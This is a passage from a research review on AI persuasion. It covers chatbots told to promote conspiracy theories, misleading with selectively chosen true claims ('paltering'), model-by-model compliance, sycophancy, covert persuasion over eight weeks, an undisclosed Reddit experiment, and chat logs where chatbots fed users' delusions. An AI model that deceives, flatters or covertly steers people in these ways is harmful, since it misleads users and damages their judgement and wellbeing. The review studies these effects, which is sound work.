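The instruction cut the promoting effect by almost two thirds and did not detectably weaken debunking. The promoting effect shrank partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really do so and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

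When the version given the instruction did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as persuasive as the standard version, or roughly 7.6 points. By these figures, about 4 of the 7 points that the instruction removed were due to weaker arguments and about 3 to failures to cooperate.

The arguments were probably weaker because the chatbot could use only real evidence, and there is usually less of that for a false theory. A chatbot that can invent facts does not have this limit.

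### Misleading people with true claims

Belief still rose by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues call the chatbot's tactic paltering, because it could pick out suggestive facts, omit their context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

Suppose someone is unsure whether NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio. A chatbot could tell her that NASA no longer has its original recordings of the first moonwalk, which is true and sounds suspicious. The claim would sound much less suspicious if the chatbot added that NASA routinely reused its tapes and that copies of the television broadcast survive. She could look up the claim, find that it is correct, and trust the chatbot more.

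To see how much the promoting effect depended on falsehoods, the researchers looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief rose by 10.7 points in those conversations in the first experiment and by 11.5 in the second, not far below the overall averages. This suggests that the effect did not depend heavily on falsehoods, but a chatbot can probably be more accurate about theories with more real evidence behind them, and those theories may also be easier to promote. The chatbot that had to be accurate also made a little under one false claim per conversation, since 5.9% of its roughly 12 checkable claims were false.

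An instruction to be accurate applies to each claim separately, so it may not prevent paltering, which misleads through the choice of true claims. Fact-checkers have the same difficulty, because they can't mark a true statement as false. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for how models with a goal distort accurate facts, draws on older research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret what they read.

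The instruction also protects people only if whoever sets up the chatbot includes it. Someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out, so a dependable safeguard would have to be built into the model.

### Differences between four models

The fourth experiment tested whether newer models had such a safeguard. It assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models. Each model kept its developer's usual safety settings and was allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

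| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so the people it was meant to persuade ended up believing the theory less. A highly capable model can therefore resist this kind of instruction, but the other three rows show that making a model more capable doesn't automatically produce this behaviour.

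Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and raised belief at least as much. This agrees with the British political experiments, where permission to invent facts didn't make a model more persuasive, but three models are too few to show that falsehoods don't help persuade people.

Claude, Grok and Gemini also lowered belief when debunking, by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points. Their effects, whether raising or lowering belief, were mostly larger than GPT-4o's. This may be because the newer models argue better, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation, and these participants were roughly ten years younger than those in the first two experiments.

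Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference. The estimated gap between belief after a promoting conversation and belief after a debunking one varied considerably by theory, from 38.7 points for the idea that the September 11 attacks were an inside job to 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51, a secret US air base.

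### What people would say in public

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

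Promoting the theory did much less. The proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 percentage points after talking with Claude and 8.5 after talking with Grok, but neither increase quite reached statistical significance. Gemini made no detectable difference, and GPT-5.2 reduced it by 20.8 points.

Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That would limit how far a false belief spreads. But participants only imagined posting, and a belief can affect how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated even if they never post about it.

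### Corrections straight after the conversation

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people with beliefs they had been tricked into, so they told everyone who had talked with a promoting chatbot that it might have used false information. Participants had to confirm that they understood this. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted each false claim. This copy had the whole earlier conversation and the first chatbot's instructions.

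In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had been through a debunking conversation also had a corrective one, which left the effect of the debunking intact.

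This is encouraging, but the conditions were about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, before anyone had repeated the false claims to a friend or built other beliefs on them. It also came with a complete record of the deception. Outside an experiment, nobody tells a misled user that the chatbot had instructions to deceive them. Because everyone received both the warning and the rebuttals, we can't tell from the results which contributed more to the correction.

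The correction also seems to have undone only part of the damage. In the first experiment, people who talked only with a debunking chatbot ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, roughly twice the drop among those who were misled and then corrected. This comparison is rough because the debunking conversation argued against the whole theory, while the correction argued against particular claims. A correction aimed at false claims would also have less to correct if the first chatbot had misled people with true ones.

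As in the debunking studies, every conversation started from the participant's own description of the theory, so the results can't show what the tailoring added.

### People who were already sure

Costello and colleagues left out firm sceptics, the people a coherence check should protect best. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing such people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, although they used puzzles instead of conspiracy theories. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was really GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students knew that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

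In the third of their four experiments, each student's last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer. After the conversation, 42% of students had switched to it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer as correct. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance.

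Here people moved to a new belief from one they were confident about. But a person can be very sure of an answer to a puzzle without anything else depending on it, while someone who is 95% sure that vaccines are safe probably has many other beliefs that support this one. Jones and colleagues also chose questions that people often get wrong, so students had reason to think their intuitions might be misleading them.

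Confidence offered some protection, with each extra 10 points of initial confidence associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of switching. It also seemed to help people resist falsehoods in particular. When students in the first experiment were unsure of their answers, GPT-4.5 persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, which is not a reliable difference. The first question they discussed was always one they felt sure about, and on that question, in the first two experiments combined, it persuaded 57% when it was wrong and 84% when it was right.

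Coherence checking would predict this, because people who know something about a subject have beliefs that a false claim can contradict. It may also explain why GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as effectively as it debunked them, since everyone in those experiments was unsure. But the evidence is mixed. In the third experiment, truth made no detectable difference on the first question. In the fourth, which used GPT-5 and mostly confident answers, the model persuaded 78% of people when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that fell just short of being reliable.

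The advantage of arguing for a true answer also seems to depend on giving reasons. During the earlier questions in the third experiment, students who received no feedback switched 81% of the time when GPT-4.5 argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. With the one-line messages, they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

### Whether people notice a bad adviser

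Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's record. Some students had an adviser that was right about all of the first four questions, and others had one that was wrong about all of them. The table shows how many students in the third experiment then accepted the adviser's false answer to the last question.

| | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Students learned the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
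| **Students didn't learn them** | 38% | 48% |

The adviser's record mattered only when students found out the correct answer after each question. Without that feedback, the adviser that had given four wrong answers was at least as persuasive as the one that had given four right ones. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the consistently wrong adviser as incorrect somewhat more often, but they were just as likely to follow its advice. This resembles Kubsch's distinction between having a doubt and acting on it.

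Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. Two thirds of the students who had seen their adviser proved right four times then let it talk them out of a correct answer. A persuader could earn trust with accurate answers that people can check, then use that trust to mislead them about something they can't check.

Students were poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students whose adviser was consistently wrong thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the adviser was deceiving them. Across the conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

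### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbots often flatter users and agree with them, even without instructions to persuade. Researchers call this sycophancy. The main danger is that the chatbot will strengthen a false belief the user already holds.

In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people who saw examples chosen to fit their guesses became 9.5 points more confident over the three rounds, compared with 5.4 points for those with an ordinary chatbot. Confidence fell by 56.8 points among people who saw random sequences of even numbers, most of whom didn't find the rule but could tell that they hadn't.

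Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions that people already held. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The first was about gun control, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, some with one that questioned it, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

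Conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, so they strengthened existing beliefs and didn't lead anyone to new ones. The disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, but that doesn't mean that people changed sides.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some agreeable chatbots supply facts that supported the user's view and others only express approval. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for strengthening attitudes, while the approval made the conversation more enjoyable. The council also changed the shopkeeper's mind by selecting evidence.

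Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People discussing a conspiracy theory they were unsure about had rated both sides as equally unbiased, perhaps because they had no firm position to defend. If so, people are least likely to suspect a one-sided selection when it favours what they already think.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in people's personal lives. The 11 leading models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot strengthened participants' existing belief that they had been in the right in a conflict and left them less willing to repair it.

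### Ordinary chatbots may be less of a problem

These experiments show that developers could build chatbots that entrench people's views, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots do so. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the standard models in Rathje's political experiments had no effect on attitudes. They also note that Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one designed to be the opposite, so their study doesn't show how either compares with using no chatbot.

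Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included that comparison. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary chatbot, talked with one instructed to be more agreeable, or went straight to the decision.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, and it was flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings. It brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

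This is probably because the chatbot's advice was informative as well as agreeable. By the 63% figure, nearly four in ten of its arguments went against the person's leaning. People have probably already thought of reasons for their own leaning, so the opposing arguments are more likely to be new to them. Participants' answers also became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. In the number puzzle, by contrast, people had little to go on except the chatbot's examples.

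The more agreeable version cancelled most of this benefit, leaving people's choices about as far apart as if they had not used a chatbot, but it never reliably pushed them further apart. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots, but their comparison was with chatbots that challenged people's views. Users may like some agreement without wanting more and more of it.

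Most people don't already have strong opinions about how to divide money in an experiment, so this result may not apply to politics or religion. It does show that a person can read arguments that mostly favour one side and still move toward the other, provided the selection isn't completely one-sided.

An AI's agreement may affect users' trust more than their beliefs. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun and Wang found that people often saw an AI as more authentic when it subtly shifted its stance towards theirs. Such shifts are harder to notice than flattery. The study was about self-driving cars, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that agreement without flattery raised participants' trust in the AI but hardly changed their attitudes to the cars.

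Researchers at Penn State found that models echoed a user's political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. This finding is about the models' behaviour, and the researchers say the effects of long-term contact with such models are still unknown. A persuader might agree with someone to win their trust and only then argue for a claim that person doubts, but none of these experiments tested the two steps together.

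## Evidence from everyday use and field experiments

In most experiments on persuasive chatbots, researchers choose a subject and pay people to discuss it. In everyday life, people choose what to ask, and they may never mention the subject a persuader cares about. The evidence about everyday use comes from a few field experiments, the chat logs of people who came to harm, and the results of recent political campaigns.

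### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views while they used it for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

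| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The percentage points in this table are shares of people giving a particular answer, not points on a 0–100 scale. By the first measure, a single open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users take part in an openly persuasive conversation.

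The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anything up to about 0.12, which is only a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow this range.

### Too few arguments or weak ones

A small average could mean that the topic rarely came up, or that the chatbot's arguments had little effect when it did. The two averages can't distinguish between these explanations. If covert discussions were as persuasive as open ones, only about one user in eleven would need to have had one to produce this result. If every user had one, each discussion must have been about a tenth as persuasive as an open one.

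Low exposure is plausible. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella analysed, only about one message in 200 expressed a political view. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day would express a political view about three times in eight weeks, and perhaps never about the policy in question. The rate may differ in other countries.

People also tend to approach economic subjects through their own finances. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Those participants mostly asked about their household budgets. Such questions give a chatbot little opportunity to argue about economic policy without changing the subject.

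Fading effects probably explain part of the gap. The covert arguments could have come at any time during the eight weeks, while the open conversation came at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o kept about 40% of its effect after a month. If effects fade at a steady rate, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would retain a little under half their effect on average by the end. That would account for a twofold difference, but the actual difference was about tenfold.

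Secrecy alone should have made the chatbot more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot intends to persuade them. Its experiment used 60 British policy positions, and one of its notices showed people the chatbot's exact instructions. But a chatbot that has to hide its aim must still answer the user's question, which probably leaves less room for argument. If the question were about groceries, the chatbot could hardly supply as many facts as the models in the British political experiments did.

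The chatbot in the eight-week experiment tailored its arguments in at least one way, by taking the side opposite each user's. To do this, it needed to know the user's position but not the reasons for it. Users who raised the topic may have revealed their reasons too, but no group had a chatbot that argued the same case without using those reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't measure a personalization effect. If the topic rarely came up, the experiment also provides little evidence about coherence checking, because most users would have had few claims to check.

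### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich compared personalized and generic arguments outside the laboratory. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply gives it an award called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with comments written by AI, without telling anyone on the forum.

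Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment. For generic comments, language models saw only the post. For personalized ones, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. For the third kind, the researchers fine-tuned a model on comments that had earned deltas so that it would match the forum's style. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model chose the best. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

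| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Forum style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Written by forum members | 3% | 2–3% |

The guessed attributes added about 1 percentage point. If the groups were the same size, each had about 160 posts, and the margin of error for the difference is about 8 points. Personalization could therefore have helped considerably or made the comments worse.

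The generic comments could also address people's reasons, because the models had the posts as input. The experiment therefore tested how much knowing someone's traits adds to persuasion when the persuader already knows their reasons. Its results are compatible with the very small gain from profiles in the British political experiments, but too imprecise to confirm it.

### Why the Reddit figures bear little weight

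The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*. The forum prohibits undisclosed AI accounts, and the moderators especially objected to targeting people based on their posting histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported criticism that nobody had given informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university declined to identify the researchers.

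Only a short, anonymous draft remains, and it describes the experiment as still under way. It leaves out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people who disliked the comments were more likely to delete their posts, leaving those posts out would make the comments look more successful than they were.

A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion, because someone can award one for a good point and still hold much the same opinion. The comparison with human comments is especially weak, because the AI comments were the best of 16 attempts while the human ones included whatever members chose to write. The comparison between generic and personalized comments is sounder because the researchers assigned posts at random, but it is too imprecise to show which kind persuades better. The posters had also asked strangers to challenge them, so we can learn little from the experiment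 about people who hadn't.

### Long conversations that reinforced delusions

Some people repeatedly bring up the same belief with a chatbot, and the chatbot agrees with them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user went from supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics to trying to found a church.

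The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many for the researchers to read closely, so they had a language model label each message using 28 categories. Its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement in 78% of the cases they checked.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, though that figure includes messages that only summarized what the user had said, which may be harmless. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. They often rephrased a user's thought, extended it, and told the user that it was unique and had grand implications. They sometimes also explained away evidence against it.

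Coherence checking would offer little protection when a chatbot repeats a user's own idea and takes it slightly further, because most of the reply already fits what the user believes. The user has also just been discussing the idea, so the beliefs that support it are most likely to come to mind. A friend who heard the same idea might raise an objection the user hadn't thought of.

In the logs, users and the chatbot also echoed each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest.

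About 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots with 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. These chatbots still behaved in ways associated with the spirals.

### What cases can show about cause

A chat log is a more reliable record of what each side said, and in what order, than a user's memory. In the logs, chatbots endorsed false beliefs and claimed abilities they didn't have, and some users went on to express more extreme beliefs. The chatbots' agreement plausibly contributed to this, since controlled experiments have found that agreeable chatbots can make people more certain of what they already think.

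The logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming ill may spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness and steer the conversation towards a belief that was already forming. Long conversations and severe delusions would then occur together even if the chatbot had no effect. The link between romantic messages and longer conversations has the same problem, because people attached to a chatbot are likely both to say so and to keep talking.

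We also can't tell from the logs how common such cases are. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed, finding many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that had no evidence of delusions. They note that their sample isn't representative, and they had no comparison group of users without delusions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbots flatter people too, so a great many users probably encounter sycophancy without becoming deluded.

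Clinical records avoid some of this selection. According to Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That count doesn't show how many of them would have become ill anyway.

*DelusionEval* holds the conversation history constant and changes the model, so it can show that one model is more likely than another to endorse a delusion, but not how a real user would have responded to the different reply. A company could get better evidence about cause by giving a less agreeable version of its chatbot to randomly chosen users and comparing how often these users and the rest developed signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, which would at least help establish how often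 such cases occur.

### Getting people to engage

Two writers have argued that laboratory results exaggerate how much influence AI has in practice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, writes that being persuasive is the easy part and getting someone's attention is the difficult part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that conditions in experiments are unusually favourable because participants have agreed to pay attention to a long conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers, but those participants were also already in a conversation.

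Response rates support this argument. Tadepalli cites an American campaign whose chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of the voters contacted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for at least an hour, which is about two or three of every thousand people contacted. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

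At that rate, a campaign that invited 10,000 people would get about 91 conversations. Even if each conversation had the effect Velez and colleagues found for open persuasion, only about 19 people would change their answer.

Tadepalli also points to the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending but performed worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Influence operations are a closer test of whether AI helps persuaders who are willing to deceive. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

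Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This doesn't fit as well with the debunking experiments, which shifted the views of even confident believers in conspiracy theories. Participants' willingness to spend several minutes discussing a belief may have mattered more than how strongly they held it.

Chatbots may be a worthwhile investment for campaigns despite poor engagement. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports their estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods. But a campaign can't use the cheaper method on a large scale if few people will talk to its chatbot.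 PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* also reports that the difficulty of getting people to engage with these chatbots currently limits their influence substantially.

### An assistant people already use

The main reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that a popular assistant doesn't need to win people's attention, because they already consult it. Users also tell it what they think, which a campaign would have to find out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that people who treat models as assistants, colleagues or partners may come to trust them and defer to them, but it also says the models may add almost nothing to existing methods of persuasion. The Huxiu article argues that if one AI service becomes the usual way to search, shop and follow politics, its owner could gain a lot of power from small effects repeated very often.

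The eight-week experiment tests this reply fairly directly, and the result is evidence against it on political issues. The chatbot had regular users and information about which side of the issue they were on, yet their views barely changed. People can give an assistant plenty of attention without thinking about the subject it has been instructed to argue about. A persuasive assistant could raise the subject itself, but its users might notice and stop trusting it.

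However, the experiment covered only one policy over eight weeks, and people may have used the researchers' chatbot differently from their own. People might trust an assistant more after relying on it for years, and one that also gave them the day's news would have many more chances to influence them.

The reply is more convincing when people ask the assistant to help them choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an eBook to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Promotion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books.

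Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Sabour and colleagues. They had 233 people consult an AI adviser about situations such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers increased people's preference for that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial situations, 79% to 87% of people still called them helpful, depending on the version, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

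Covert persuasion can evidently be powerful when the user has asked for advice on what the persuader wants to influence. These participants probably also had few firm beliefs about the options, so a recommendation contradicted little that they already thought. Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe about the wider subject. In Gorodnichenko and Heil's trial, the AI generally recommended cutting back, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their actual spending. Their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation stayed largely the same.

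A very small political effect could matter if one company's assistant reached enough people. One percentage point among 10 million users is 100,000 people, and the average in the eight-week experiment includes users who never raised the topic. But that chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, so in an evenly divided population most of the changes would cancel out. To swing a vote, a company would have to argue for the same side with everyone. If half its users already agreed, a shift of one point among the rest would change 50,000 answers, assuming the effect is real and lasts until the vote.
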